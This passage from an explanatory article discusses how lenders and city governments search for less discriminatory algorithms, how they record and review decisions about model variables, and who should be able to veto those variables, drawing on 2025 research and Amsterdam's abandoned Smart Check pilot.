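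The law does not specify how much accuracy an alternative may lose in exchange for less disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective," and discusses a rule that would require, for instance, two points less disparity for each point of accuracy lost. Set B loses 0.2 points of accuracy and reduces disparity by 6 points, so it would easily pass that rule but fail a strict reading of "equally effective."

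Many lenders also make the search harder by withholding data on race, and even fairness test results, from the people who build the models. They fear that using such data during development would count as disparate treatment. One engineer described modelers who "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives modelers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they may run it, so they cannot work out the demographic data by trial and error.

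Companies also object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) defines a sufficient search and gives a procedure for showing that a company has completed one. Stopping can be reasonable because improvement can become less likely as the search continues. For example, if a lender generates equally accurate models at random, the chance that the next one has a smaller disparity than all n before it is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 200 after 199 models. This calculation covers only the kind of model the lender is already generating, so it cannot rule out a better one that uses different variables.

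*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a first step that takes less work, comparing types of model before fine-tuning any of them. The researchers trained five types on US mortgage records from 2021 to predict which applications lenders had denied. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white applicants was 4 percentage points for a nearest-neighbor model, 10 for logistic regression and 43 for a random forest. The types also differed in accuracy, so the comparison was not strictly between equally good models.

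Adding race as an input changed accuracy little for three of the five types: logistic regression, nearest neighbors and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the variables as unrelated among people with the same outcome. It slightly improved the random forest's accuracy and had widely varying effects on single decision trees. Small changes in accuracy could still come with larger changes for applicants. In a simulation of a lender with $1 billion to lend, several models, including the random forest, denied fewer Black applicants when given race as an input.

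These results are weak evidence about real risk because the data do not show who repaid. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower would repay and every rejected applicant would default. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with past lenders' decisions, including any prejudice in them. They also describe some changes in accuracy as gains in fairness, but their accuracy chart does not measure fairness. US lenders could not use race as an input in any case, but they can compare types of model, and the study gives them a reason to.

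### What to write down

A decision record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the choice. For each variable, it should list the source, the reason for considering it, the test results, the objections, who decided, and what would reopen the decision. Rejected variables need entries too, or a later team may add them back without knowing why they were dropped. The city in the example chose set B, and two entries from its record follow.

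| | Missed appointments without a valid reason | Number of addresses in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Keep | Reject |
| Source | Appointment system, where staff enter the reason for each absence | Population register |
| Reason for considering it | The city may lack current information about people it has not seen | People who move often may forget to report a change in their household |
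| Test results | Without it, set B misses 690 cases instead of 600 and wrongly flags 1,275 people instead of 1,260 | Adding it to set B cuts missed cases from 600 to 400 but raises wrong flags from 1,260 to 1,440, with 225 more in group 2 and 45 fewer in group 1 |
| Objections | Claimants' council: staff do not always record illness | Fraud team: rejecting it leaves 200 wrong payments undetected |
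| Answer | Staff must ask about the reason before an absence counts | The city counts a wrongful investigation as twice as serious as a missed case, because it can delay money that people live on |
| Who decided | Director of benefits, on March 3, before the pilot | Director of benefits, on March 3, before the pilot |
| What would reopen it | A check finds that more than 5% of recorded absences had a valid reason | The city replaces home visits with a letter, or new data show a gap between the groups of less than 3 points with the variable included |

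The record should also identify the saved data and code behind each result. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its bias report. The differences were too large to be rounding errors, although the overall conclusions held.

El Aazani and colleagues, the committee that judged Rotterdam's variables, want cities to tell people which criteria led to their selection, in a form as plain as "your age is between A and B and you have housing type C." If a city cannot write such a sentence from its record, the model is probably too complicated for this purpose. The committee also advises continuously checking a random sample of people alongside those the model selects. The sample shows what the model misses, and so provides evidence for reopening a decision.

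### Who can veto a variable

At several of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, the fair lending team could only advise. An executive could decide that a less discriminatory model was not worth the cost and accept the legal risk. Amsterdam's Participation Council got some variables removed but could not stop the pilot. Members of the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

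The institution's lawyer or data protection officer should have a final veto over variables that the law forbids. A fairness reviewer who does not report to the project's manager should be able to block any other variable until a named senior official overrules the objection in writing. A council of affected people should have the same power, but elected representatives or, in a company, the board should make the final decision. Whoever blocks a variable should show the developers the results behind the objection, so they know what to fix.

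Removing a variable can shift errors onto others, which is a reason not to make the affected people's veto final, although they have a claim to a final veto because they suffer the consequences. In the example, dropping the addresses leads to 45 more wrong flags in group 1, so a council made up mainly of people from group 2 should not make that decision alone. The power to object to variables also does not replace a say in whether the model should exist. Amsterdam met the Participation Council's objection to age but went ahead with a project that the council wanted to end.

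### Telling a decision from paperwork

Black and colleagues describe "defensive documentation," which is written to justify a model to regulators rather than to find a better one. A typical memo lists the variables, the model's performance, the test results, and any less discriminatory models found, with the reasons for rejecting them. A cynical team could fill in every heading as easily as an honest one, so a reviewer needs to check more than whether the memo is complete.

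Dates are the easiest part of the record to check. The file history should show that the institution chose its measure of fairness and its tolerance for lost accuracy before it saw the results. The institution should also have kept the rejected models, so that a developer can run one again and get the recorded numbers. At one lender in the interviews, staff often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because they were "not sure what we would change." Such a lender's record might contain a persuasive justification but no alternatives that anyone had tried.

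A reviewer can also ask what the tests and objections changed. If every proposed variable passed and every objection received the same answer, the institution probably made its decision before it ran the tests or heard the objections. The people who objected can say whether the record states their views correctly. The named decision-maker should be able to explain from memory why the institution rejected a particular variable and what it gave up by doing so.

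Amsterdam's project passes much of this review because objections changed the list of variables and bad results ended the pilot, but its public record falls short. The city last updated the register entry in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman stopped the project. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but in it the city still describes the pilot in the present tense and claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry omits the pilot's results and the reason the city abandoned the model.
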